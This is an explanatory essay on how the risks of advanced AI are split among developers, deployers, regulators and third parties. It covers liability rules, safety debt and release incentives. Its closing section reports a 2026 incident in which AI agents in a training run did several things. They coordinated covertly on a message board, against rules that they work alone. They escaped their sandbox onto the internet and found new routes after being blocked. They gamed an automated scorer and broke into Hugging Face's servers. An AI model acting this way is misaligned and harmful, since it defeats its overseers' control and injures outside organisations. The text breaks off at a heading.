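# Who Bears the Risk When Advanced AI Goes Wrong: Developers, Regulators or the Public

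## The parties involved and what it means to bear a risk

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can harm people and firms that never chose to use it. The party that bears the loss is often different from the party that decided how much to spend on preventing it, and much of the argument over who should bear the risks of AI is about this mismatch. Lawyers and economists have had similar arguments about cars, medicines and factories. AI is more complicated because several organisations usually contribute to a single system, and much of the evidence about its safety stays inside the company that trained the underlying model.

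AI agents have made the question of who bears the risk more pressing. An agent is a program in which a model takes actions by itself, such as sending requests or changing files, rather than only answering as a chatbot does. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into the computer systems of outside organisations, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues note in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026). A common complaint is that developers add safeguards late and the public bears the risk in the meantime. The backlog of missing safeguards is sometimes called AI safety debt, meaning the cost of closing the gaps between the safeguards a system has and those its safety claims require. Judging the complaint requires identifying the parties and the risks each one bears.

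### From the data centre to the taxpayer

The parties are easier to see in a mundane accident than in a spectacular one. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's data service and slows it down for everyone else. Suppose the data service belongs to a small firm that sells flight data. The firm never bought the agent and has no contract with anyone who did, but it loses customers because its service has become so slow.

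A chain of organisations stands behind the agent. An infrastructure provider rents out the computers. A developer trained the model and decided which safeguards it has. A deployer, say a software company, built a price-monitoring product on that model. A user, say a travel agency, subscribed to the product and entered the setting that caused the trouble. The data firm is the third party, harmed by a system it did not build, sell or use. Other parties have a role without supplying or using the software. An insurer may have agreed to cover one party's losses. A regulator is responsible for writing and enforcing the rules, and may fail to do so. Taxpayers fund the regulator and sometimes cover losses that nobody else can.

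In practice, several deployers may work on one system, in sequence or in parallel, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that no single actor fully understands how the whole system works. Roles can also change. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act treats a downstream company that substantially modifies a high-risk system as that system's provider.

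The agent itself is missing from the list because no court can make it pay, but people still blame it. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in invented cases of accidental harm involving generative AI, and 36 per cent put some of the fault on the AI system. The researchers then explained that the system is not a legal person and had everyone divide the fault again among victim, deployer and user. In 27 to 73 per cent of the records that had blamed the AI, depending on the method of counting, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user. Blame that moves to the victim can reduce compensation. Where the law deducts the victim's share of fault, a victim who is 1 per cent at fault for a $100,000 loss recovers $99,000. However, the invented victims had done things that jurors could fault. One had posted the videos that let a fraudster clone a voice. Jurors would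 probably put less blame on a victim that had merely run its service, such as a data firm.

The firm's more basic problem is finding anyone to sue. In the original example, it can see the traffic but cannot identify the account behind it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found effects on third parties clearly visible in 30 of the artifacts it examined, yet these rarely came with notice to the people affected, an identifier for the action or a way to challenge it. It also observes that the party who grants an agent permission is often not the one who needs a remedy. Even once the firm has found the chain of parties involved, each can blame the next, or the machine. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that designers and operators may cite an agent's autonomy to escape liability. It also quotes the opposing principle, that at least one human entity should answer for every uncompensated direct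 harm an agent causes, though this principle does not settle which entity that should be.

### Prevention, payment and proof

People who say that a company "bears the risk" may mean any of three burdens, which are easily confused.

Prevention costs money whether or not an accident ever happens. The developer could cap the number of requests its agent tools can send per hour. The deployer could monitor outgoing traffic, the travel agency could check its settings, and the data firm could buy a filter against floods of queries. Each would pay for its own measure.

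The data firm bears the cost of the harm itself, because the damage happens there, unless a law, a contract or an insurance policy moves that cost to someone else. Doing nothing therefore also allocates the loss to a party, in this case the third party.

Non-lawyers tend to overlook the burden of proof. Under a rule of negligence (liability for failing to take reasonable care), the injured party has to show what the other side did wrong. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal identities, and it covers its tracks. Weil writes that in Rhode Island the victims would have to prove that the developer failed to take a specific precaution that would have prevented the injury, which may be impossible. Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped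 design, would instead require them to show that the conduct would be a legal wrong if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. Victims, as outsiders, would have a better chance of proving this.

The developer can also bear the burden of proof before anything goes wrong. A drug company, for example, may not sell a medicine until the regulator accepts its evidence. Some AI developers have voluntarily taken a similar approach. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several applied stronger safeguards during 2025 because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a danger threshold. These developers spent money on safeguards without proof of danger, whereas a court would usually dismiss a claim that lacked such proof.

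Shifting one burden does not necessarily shift the others. If a government required developers to show, before release, that their agents cannot flood outside services, developers would bear the burden of proof and much of the burden of prevention. If an agent flooded the data firm anyway, the firm might still have to absorb its losses, because the approval requirement would not itself provide compensation. A taxpayer-funded scheme could cover all the firm's losses but give no one in the chain a new reason to prevent the next flood.

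The party that pays for an accident may not be the party that ends up poorer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that sells access to its model to several competing deployers, each of which bargains over its fee. Accidents cost the deployers money through fines or lost reputation, and both sides can pay for extra safety training. The developer may spend too little on safety because it recovers, through fees, only part of the value its safety work creates for others. If a regulator shifts some of the deployers' existing liability to the developer, the developer in the model raises its fees to cover what it now owes, and safety spending and profits stay the same.

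Adding liability that nobody in the chain carried before gives everyone more reason to invest in safety, but it also lowers profits, which leaves less money to invest. In Tsoy's model, the first effect is larger where training can remove most of the new cost. The model excludes catastrophic risks and depends on parties being able to bargain, and the flight-data firm has no fee to renegotiate. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), contracts allocate losses between deployer and provider but not to the person harmed. How developer and deployer split the losses may therefore matter less than whether either of them bears any.

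### Externalities, moral hazard and the cheapest cost avoider

Economists use the term externality for a cost that an activity imposes on people who had no part in the decision. Factory smoke is the textbook case, and the data firm's lost customers are another. Weil contrasts these third parties with users, who can switch to a competitor or demand their money back when a product hurts them. Third parties can do neither, so developers, deployers and users keep the benefits of the agent while other people bear some of its costs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the incentive to invest in safety weakens further where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

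If this account is right, we would expect companies to leave known and affordable safeguards unused. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) offers some support. It holds that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. This is an expert group's judgement, given without a count of incidents, but it suggests that ignorance is only part of the problem.

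Let *x* be spending on a safeguard, *p(x)* the chance of an accident given that spending, and *h* the harm if it happens. Society does best when *x + p(x)h* is as small as possible. A company that expects to pay only a share *s* of the harm will instead minimise *x + s·p(x)h*, so when *s* is zero its cheapest choice is to spend nothing. To use invented figures for the flight-data case, suppose the harm is $1 million and has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year if nobody acts.

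| Who acts | Safeguard | Yearly cost | Chance of harm left | Expected harm left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Developer | Ceiling on requests, built into the agent tools | $20,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Deployer | Monitoring of outgoing traffic | $30,000 | 2% | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Data firm | Filter on incoming traffic | $60,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $70,000 |

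The developer's ceiling prevents $90,000 of expected harm for $20,000. A developer that never pays for the harm will not build the ceiling to prevent it. One that expects to pay more than about 22 per cent of the harm (20,000 divided by 90,000) will, so even partial liability can be enough. Left to itself, the data firm would buy its filter, since $70,000 is less than $100,000. This would mostly prevent the accident, but for $70,000 instead of $20,000, and the third party would then be paying for prevention as well.

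The idea behind the table comes from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi. His 1970 book *The costs of accidents* defined the goal of accident law as reducing the costs of accidents and of avoiding them as far as a society fairly can. In practice, this means finding the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply, and placing the cost on that party. Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, explain that Calabresi wanted this to replace the search for fault, with the best-placed actor strictly liable, that is, liable however careful it had been. They also set out the three kinds of cost he considered: injuries and their avoidance, the spreading of losses, and administration.

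In the table, the developer is the cheapest cost avoider, but slightly different facts would change that. If the travel agency in the original example could have caught the agent's misconfiguration with a $500 check, the agency, as the user, should bear the cost. The rule also works poorly when several parties each control part of the remedy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, drawing on the economics of accident law, points out that any party without liability will then tend to under-invest in precautions. Tsoy's fees weaken this objection when the parties bargain well, but they do not remove it.

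Richard Posner, a US appeals judge who reviewed Calabresi's book when it appeared and again decades later, thought the cheapest cost avoider was a useful simplification but doubted much of the rest. Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, objects that Calabresi condemned the fault system without studying how it worked, and cites later research in which negligence liability reduced accidents, including car accidents. Posner also points out that compensation is a transfer. When the developer pays the data firm $1 million, society is no richer; on this view, society gains when the prospect of paying prevents accidents. But the transfer may decide whether a small firm without reserves survives, which is why Calabresi's scheme treated spreading losses as a separate aim.

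Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear the loss. It is closely related to the externality, and writers on AI often conflate the two. If the deployer had been paying for its own accidents, then bought insurance and stopped watching the traffic, that would be moral hazard. The cause is usually a promise of cover, but an expectation of cover can be enough. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats moral hazard separately from "charity hazard", in which people skip insurance because they count on being helped, and from the question of whether the leading AI companies are too big to fail. In those last two cases, the party expected to cover the loss is often the taxpayer.

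### What 272 experts said about exposure and responsibility

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence on how specialists see this division. It reports a Delphi study, a survey in repeated anonymous rounds in which experts see one another's ratings and reasons and can revise their own. The study drew 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The panel considered 24 risks, from discrimination to cyberattacks, and rated seven kinds of actor on two 5-point scales. The actors were general-purpose developers, specialised developers, deployers, infrastructure providers, governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies), users, and "affected stakeholders" (those indirectly affected by AI decisions or outputs, such as the flight-data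 firm).

An actor's vulnerability combined exposure (how far its people, operations and assets interact with or depend on AI systems) and sensitivity (how badly it would suffer if the hazard occurred). Its responsibility combined obligation (how far it should take the lead on a risk), capability (whether it has the skills and resources) and causal influence (how far it causes or contributes to the harm).

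The experts rated users and affected stakeholders as the most vulnerable, with medians of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks. Median responsibility ratings were 4 to 5 for general-purpose developers and governance actors, but only 2 to 3 on most risks for affected stakeholders. The experts also considered developers vulnerable to lawsuits, regulation and reputational damage, with median vulnerability ratings typically 3 to 4. Infrastructure providers mostly scored 2 for vulnerability.

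Saeri and colleagues call the mismatch a form of moral hazard. Under the stricter definition, it is an externality, and would be moral hazard only if developers took more risk because others bear the loss. The survey did not measure whether they do. Such a mismatch is also normal, as the researchers acknowledge. Passengers are more vulnerable to plane crashes than aircraft engineers are, but nobody concludes that passengers should be responsible for aircraft safety. Aviation addresses the mismatch with mandatory standards, enforcement and liability. The researchers judge that comparable mechanisms for AI are at an early stage or absent.

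The ratings are mainly about preventing harm and who gets hurt. They do not establish who should pay compensation or who should have to prove what, and the seven actors did not include insurers or taxpayers. The definition of exposure also fits the flight-data firm poorly, because the firm neither depended on the agent nor chose to interact with it. Experts gave one score for responsibility as a whole, so a 5 may reflect duty for a regulator but skill for a developer. Only capability comes close to Calabresi's test, and it does not account for cost.

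The panel consisted of AI risk specialists, some of whom volunteered, and such people may worry more than their colleagues do. Seventy-nine per cent came from Europe or North America. Each rated only the risks they claimed to know, so the number of raters ranged from 34 to 163 per risk. The study's most quoted result, a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years from 18 of the 24 risks, rests on a one-sentence description of a "business as usual" scenario. The alternative, in which governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", was described just as briefly, and experts may have pictured quite different policies. This vagueness affects the severity estimates more than the ratings of actors.

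Some panellists rejected the majority view. One argued that users should bear more responsibility than developers, because nobody can make a general-purpose tool harmless and keep it useful. This expert compared developers to knife makers, who would sell blunt knives if they were held responsible for stabbings. The same expert saw no way to hold infrastructure providers responsible without giving up privacy. Another argued that these providers often control which models and checking tools their customers can get, and at what price. Saeri and colleagues think better evidence could in principle settle disagreements about vulnerability. They regard disagreements about responsibility as largely normative, because these depend on how much weight one gives to near and distant causes and on where in the chain liability ought to sit.

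## How a late or outdated safeguard moves risk to the public

Written out in full, the complaint about late safeguards has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A system becomes more capable, or people start using it in new ways, so that some harm becomes more likely or more severe.
2. The safeguards against that harm stay as they were.
3. The developer earns more by releasing the system now, or by leaving it in use, than by waiting for the safeguards to catch up.
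4. Until they do, people who had no say in the timing would bear most of the loss if the harm occurred.
5. The developer therefore has a reason to close the gap later than those people would choose, and they carry the risk in the meantime.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned in a prospectus filed in October 2026, before it sold shares to the public, that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A prospectus lists almost anything that could go wrong, so the warning does not prove that the company's safeguards lag behind its models. The revenue figures are harder to discount. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 per cent of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models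 less than six months old, which makes a late launch very expensive.

Whether outsiders would bear the loss depends on the law and on insurance, so it has to be checked case by case. The legal scholar Noam Kolt gives the example of AI tools that write code for programmers. A programmer with a faulty tool produces worse software, but the people who later use that software suffer most from its security holes, even though they never used the tool. They would struggle to recover anything from the tool's developer because the programmer should have checked the code, each victim may have lost too little to sue alone, and the total damage may exceed what any company could pay. The Delphi panel likewise rated affected stakeholders among the most vulnerable.

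The conclusion is only about incentives. A developer with a reason to release early may still wait, and an early release may sometimes leave society better off.

### Missing safeguards and stale ones

A safeguard can be missing at release, like the request limit that nobody built into the price-monitoring agent, or it can be adequate at release and become outdated later. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists ordinary events that can make a safeguard outdated: model updates, retraining, new data, changes to the software around the model, and connections to new tools. Any of these can invalidate evidence that was sound when the developer collected it.

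A safeguard can become outdated even when the system it protects has not changed. When researchers find a flaw in software, they customarily tell the maker privately and wait, usually 90 days, before publishing. The wait protects users only if attackers do not find the flaw in the meantime. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, point out that AI agents can now find such flaws independently and cheaply, and that the time attackers need to turn a published patch into a working attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours. The same 90-day wait now protects people less because other people's AI has improved.

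Whether a safeguard was missing at release or became outdated later matters when assigning responsibility. If it was missing, someone at the developer decided to launch without it or failed to check. If it became outdated, the developer may have made no decision and just kept selling the system while a deployer connected a new tool or attackers became more skilled. A check before release would catch a missing safeguard, but not one that becomes outdated afterwards. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) adds that the evidence behind a release decision goes out of date at different rates in different systems, often in jumps, so a fixed yearly review could come too late for one system and be unnecessary for another.

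*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) discusses a safety case about scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals while deceiving its overseers. It recommends naming in advance the events that would force a reassessment, such as a jump in capability or a wider deployment. The reviewers warn that without these triggers, even a well-built safety case "degrades silently".

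Some safeguards are hard to classify as late or outdated because they were inadequate from the start but looked adequate to everyone. Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* that Anthropic told investors that models sometimes develop unexpected capabilities in training, and that these may come to light only after deployment, once they have caused a significant safety incident. The public is then as exposed as if the developer had known, but the case for blaming the developer is weaker and depends on how hard it looked for such capabilities.

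### AI safety debt

Programmers use the term technical debt for shortcuts that save time now but take more work to fix later. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) lists the forms this takes in AI, including "ethical debt", which often becomes visible only after deployment. In one of its examples, a healthcare system trained on data that lacked diversity recommends unequal treatment for patients of different races. The shortcut then harms patients who had no part in taking it.

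Wallich and Douglas (April 2026) apply the idea to safeguards and distinguish principal, interest and exposure. The principal is the cost of closing the gap today, interest is what waiting adds to that cost, and exposure is the harm that could occur while the gap stays open.

Exposure needs separate treatment because it can fall on someone other than the developer, as in the flight-data example. Suppose a ceiling on requests would cost the developer $20,000 to build before release but $30,000 a year later, because the developer would then also have to retest the products that customers had built on the tool. The developer pays both the $20,000 principal and the $10,000 of interest for the year. The data firm bears the exposure, which is the $90,000 of expected harm that the ceiling would have prevented during that year. If launching without the ceiling earns the developer more than $10,000,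 the developer comes out ahead.

A developer that delays a safeguard pays only the extra cost of adding it later, while the public bears the risk in the meantime. The public is therefore better protected when delay is expensive for the developer. If customers quickly come to depend on an unsafe feature, for example, fixing it later costs more, so the developer has a selfish reason to fix it early. The developer has no such reason if the safeguard costs the same to add at any time.

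Wallich and Douglas would record each gap on a "debt card" with six fields. Such a record is most useful if it identifies the safety claim that the gap undermines, the person able to close it, and the event that will force a decision. A company would then find it harder to postpone a safeguard without anyone having decided to. One weakness is that the developer fills in the card. A dated note showing that the company knew about a gap would also help a victim's lawyer, which gives the company a reason to write vaguely or not at all.

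### When a harm can be contained

Developers often release a system with known gaps and rely on monitoring to catch problems. According to Wallich and Douglas, a harm can be contained this way only if detecting it and responding take less time in total than the harm takes to occur.

An earlier version of this idea comes from computer security, where Winn Schwartau expressed it as *P > D + R*. *P* is how long a protective device holds out, *D* is the time to detect an attack and *R* is the time to react. Schwartau's example is a jewellery shop whose window offers no protection. The alarm goes off after a second and the police arrive two minutes later, so the robbers have 121 seconds to work. Stronger glass would help more than a better alarm, which could shorten the delay by at most one second.

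Wallich and Douglas give the example of a chatbot that becomes an agent able to use tools. As an illustration with invented times, suppose a company's chatbot answers customers' questions about their accounts. Staff review the conversations within 24 hours and need another four to correct a mistake, for a total of 28 hours. A wrong answer does no damage until a customer acts on it, which typically takes three days, so the company can reasonably claim that it catches most errors in time.

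The company then lets the system change customer records and send payments. The language model is the same, and its filters still catch the same bad sentences. But a mistaken payment takes seconds, and the review still takes 28 hours. The new use has made the safeguard outdated and the company's claim false, even though the review hasn't changed. Some of the people exposed may not be customers, since the agent can now act on other people's records and accounts.

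Comparing the times also helps in choosing a remedy. The company could hire staff to watch every action in real time, which would be expensive. It could hold each payment for 48 hours, delaying the harm enough that the old review is fast enough again. It could also require a person to approve payments above a certain size, or withdraw the ability to pay. Any of these would reduce the debt, and the holding period may cost very little.

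No holding period helps once a harm is irreversible. Nobody can recall a leaked medical record, or a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download, so the response time is effectively infinite and only prevention helps. In other cases, the response includes steps the developer does not control. In Landolt and colleagues' model of a race over a software flaw, the defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while the attacker can stop at the first method that works.

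The rule is only as reliable as the times used in it. An average of three days does little to help a customer who acts on bad advice within an hour. The detection time may also be wrong if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic told investors that this problem significantly limits its ability to assess safety.

### An early release in figures

The strength of the incentive to release early depends on the sums involved. In a hypothetical case, a developer has finished a model and found a gap in its safeguards. Releasing the model now carries a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of harm to third parties, an expected harm of $1 billion. Fixing the gap would remove this risk entirely, but it would delay release by two months and cost the developer $300 million in profit a month, or $600 million in total.

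Waiting costs $600 million and prevents $1 billion of expected harm, so on these figures society should wait. But a developer that expects to pay for 10 per cent of any harm expects to save only $100 million by waiting, so it releases without waiting. It will wait only if it expects to pay for more than 60 per cent.

Suppose users would also lose $500 million in benefits during the two-month delay, beyond what they would pay for the model. They might be patients who are diagnosed later or firms that go without a useful tool. The delay would then cost society $1.1 billion, making early release the better choice by $100 million.

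| Whose costs | Expected cost of releasing now | Cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that expects to pay 10% of the harm | $100 million | $600 million | Release |
| Developer that expects to pay 60% | $600 million | $600 million | Either |
| Developer that expects to pay all of it | $1 billion | $600 million | Wait |
| Society, counting profit and harm | $1 billion | $600 million | Wait |
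| Society, also counting users' lost benefit | $1 billion | $1.1 billion | Release |

The profit figure is reasonable. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent, which is roughly $600 million a month in adjusted operating profit. A delayed model would cost the company only part of that, because older models would go on selling.

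The argument's premises all still hold after adding the users' benefit: the safeguard is late, the developer gains, and third parties carry $1 billion of expected harm that they did not choose. But the fact that the developer chose this risk for others does not show that it should have waited. Third parties might still have a claim to compensation, since a gain to society as a whole does not help the people who lose by it.

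Making developers pay for all the harm can also make them too cautious when most of the benefit goes to other people. In this example, a fully liable developer would wait, because $1 billion is more than $600 million. It would ignore the users' $500 million benefit because it cannot collect that money, even though including it makes an early release better for society.

A small change in the estimated chance of disaster can reverse this result, though. If the chance is 1.2 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the expected harm rises to $1.2 billion and society should wait. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented accident that precisely. The developer usually makes the estimate, and because it would bear 10 per cent of the harm, it would release on either figure. The calculation also treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion, but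 most people who might be ruined would consider it worse.

It also matters whether the delay would prevent the harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models decisions about releasing AI systems for download, concludes that the value of holding a system back depends on whose access the delay postpones. If attackers already have an adequate substitute, a delay may hinder them little while leaving defenders without the system. Suppose half the risk in the illustration would remain because attackers could use a rival's model. Waiting would then prevent $500 million of expected harm at a cost of $600 million, and society should prefer release even without counting the benefits to users.

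A developer can also release a system to some people before others. Landolt and colleagues note that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities before its public release. In their model, a developer decides how long defenders have a new system to themselves, and defenders and attackers then race to find and use flaws. A head start helps the defenders, but giving both sides the system at once does not help them and can leave them worse off. A panel of language models estimated what each side could do, and the imagined developer cares about the defenders' welfare as well as its own costs. A developer that cared only about profit would presumably choose a shorter head start.

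### Learning by deploying

Some safety debt may also be rational because developers learn about safety by deploying systems. Laboratory tests cannot reproduce everything that millions of users will try. If a developer would learn little by waiting, insisting on closing all safety gaps before deployment may delay the evidence it needs to close them.

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues that companies should adopt imperfect safety practices early and revise them often, as they do with products. Karnofsky's reasons are that risk management in other industries took decades to mature, and that it may be impossible to get solid answers about the most dangerous AI capabilities until systems with those capabilities exist. This argument does not by itself justify releasing a model without safeguards. Karnofsky discloses being married to Anthropic's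 president and having a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through that marriage.

Wallich and Douglas's containment rule narrows the objection considerably. Deployment is a defensible way to learn about slow, reversible harms, but a poor way to learn about others. When the chatbot gives poor advice, the company can learn from the mistake with little harm done if staff correct it before anyone acts. The company also learns something if the agent empties an account in seconds, but the account holder bears the loss.

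*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models the problem mathematically. A firm learns about a technology by scaling it up and by letting time pass, but scaling up cannot be undone and waiting delays the gains. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it tends to move too fast because it bears too little of the harm or captures too much of the benefit.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology itself, given only what it knows, and forbids the firm to go faster. The firm may go slower. They assume the firm is more eager to expand than society is, so it will hold back only when it has learned something worrying or expects to, and society gains from that restraint. They prove that no other policy offers a better worst-case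 guarantee across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences of this kind it might have.

The proof assumes that a regulator can measure the scale of a technology, enforce the cap and value the outcomes correctly. These are strong assumptions for AI. Still, the result undermines the idea that learning by deployment justifies full deployment. In the earlier illustration, the developer might learn much of what it wants to know by releasing to 5 per cent of users for two months. If harm rises in proportion to use, expected harm during those months would be 5 per cent of that from full release. If one malicious user is enough to cause the whole loss, the smaller release reduces expected harm only by making it less likely that such a user has access.

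### Competition

Competition makes waiting more expensive for the developer than the illustration has so far assumed. Suppose some customers leave for rivals during the two months and never return, costing the developer another $600 million in future profit. Waiting now costs the developer $1.2 billion, more than the entire expected harm, so even a developer certain to compensate every victim in full would release early. Yet society does not lose much of that extra $600 million, because rivals earn it instead.

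Anthropic's early history suggests that a developer can lose a lot of money by delaying a release for safety testing. Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back for more safety testing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race that Anthropic had hoped to avoid began anyway. The decision to wait probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*.

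In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It had made the pledge in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, adds that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

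This reasoning is convenient for Anthropic, but it has some merit, because one company's pause may achieve little if a rival's model would expose the public to the same danger. However, every developer can reason the same way, and if all of them do, every gap in safeguards stays open.

Anthropic's new policy keeps a weaker commitment. According to the forum post *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, the company must delay a dangerous model until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it has used up its lead. The length of the delay depends partly on how far behind competitors are. If a fix takes two months and the lead is one month, the policy lets Anthropic release the model after the first month, which leaves the public exposed during the second.

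Self-interest may not restrain developers enough, even when a failure could destroy them too, because each may ignore the harm to others. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two competing firms in which a failed deployment ruins both. Let *π* be the chance that deployment goes well, *I* the investment and *D* the cost of ruin to each firm. If the winner takes the whole market, a firm that counts only its own possible ruin will deploy when the prize is worth more than *(I + (1 − π)D)/π*. The threshold for the two firms together is *(I + 2(1 − π)D)/π*, because it counts the ruin of both. With invented values of $1 billion for *I*, $10 billion for *D* and 90 per cent for *π*, the firm deploys for any prize above about $2.2 billion, while the joint threshold is about $3.3 billion. Counting harm to anyone else would raise the joint threshold further.

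Competition also affects how much developers spend on safety and how their safeguards work. Anthropic told investors that it must divide limited funds among computing power, staff and safety, and that the returns on safety spending are unclear. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic used about 6 per cent of its AI research computing power for safety work in a sample week in July 2026. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how much computing power the safety work needed.

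Safeguards that interrupt legitimate work can drive customers away. When OpenAI warned in September 2026 that the safeguards on its new Astra model might wrongly slow or stop users' tasks, Anthropic was advertising 85 per cent fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Customers notice interruptions, but third parties cannot tell whether a drop in interventions means that a filter has become more accurate or weaker.

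Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that competition can also spread good practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build more powerful systems, which pushes its rivals to do the same. Recruits and customers can reward only the practices they know about, and they mostly cannot see a backlog of missing safeguards.

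Developers sometimes delay models over safety concerns. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own researchers raised such concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In November Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. In an essay, Amodei called this delay substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16 per cent the day it announced the delay, which suggests that investors did not see it as a disaster, though one day's trading is weak evidence. In the same essay, Amodei called for blocking any developer from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety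 and security, rather than leaving such delays to individual companies.

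## The 2026 record: how long gaps lasted and who absorbed the cost

In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered the computer systems of outside organisations during security tests. Developers run these tests before releasing a model to learn how good it is at breaking into computers. They give the model practice targets inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and switch off some of the safeguards used in customers' versions, since these would hide what the model can do. The sandbox is then the main protection for everybody else, and in these cases it failed.

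The incidents help test the argument about late safeguards because two of the companies published dates, and the record shows how long gaps stayed open and who suffered from them. The incidents do not show that the prospect of earlier revenue kept the gaps open, since none of them followed a hurried launch. The model behind most of the damage at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

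### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 12 May, an agent in an OpenAI training run left a note for other agents on an internal service they shared, although each was supposed to work alone. The notes grew into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet without permission, and one of the company's teams noticed both problems around then, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In early July, the leaders responsible for security incidents still did not know about the board or did not understand what it meant.

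They had other chances. OpenAI's technical report, published alongside that post, describes an alert on 27 June. On-call staff traced it to agents under test and advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded the shared service and knocked it out, OpenAI took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way onto the internet and another way to pass messages.

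The agents were trying to cheat by fooling the automated scorer, and many had tasks that could not be solved as set. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of the company's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

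Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement. According to Hugging Face's own dates, set out in Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, it cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, after the agents had begun attacking OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI connected this activity to the breach the next day, told Hugging Face, and disclosed it publicly on 21 July.

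OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and wrote in a blog post the same day that they "should have". The blog post's wording goes beyond conceding that an earlier response was possible and is close to an admission that the company failed to do something it ought to have done.

Most of this chronology relies on OpenAI's own statements. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, took no payment for its investigation, but OpenAI set the dates it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the published text. The investigation did not cover the May warnings, OpenAI's own investigation or the company's planned repairs. METR's staff also disclose that concern about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in influenced their editing, though they stand by their conclusions. There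 is therefore little independent evidence about what the company knew, although the evidence about what the agents did is good.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

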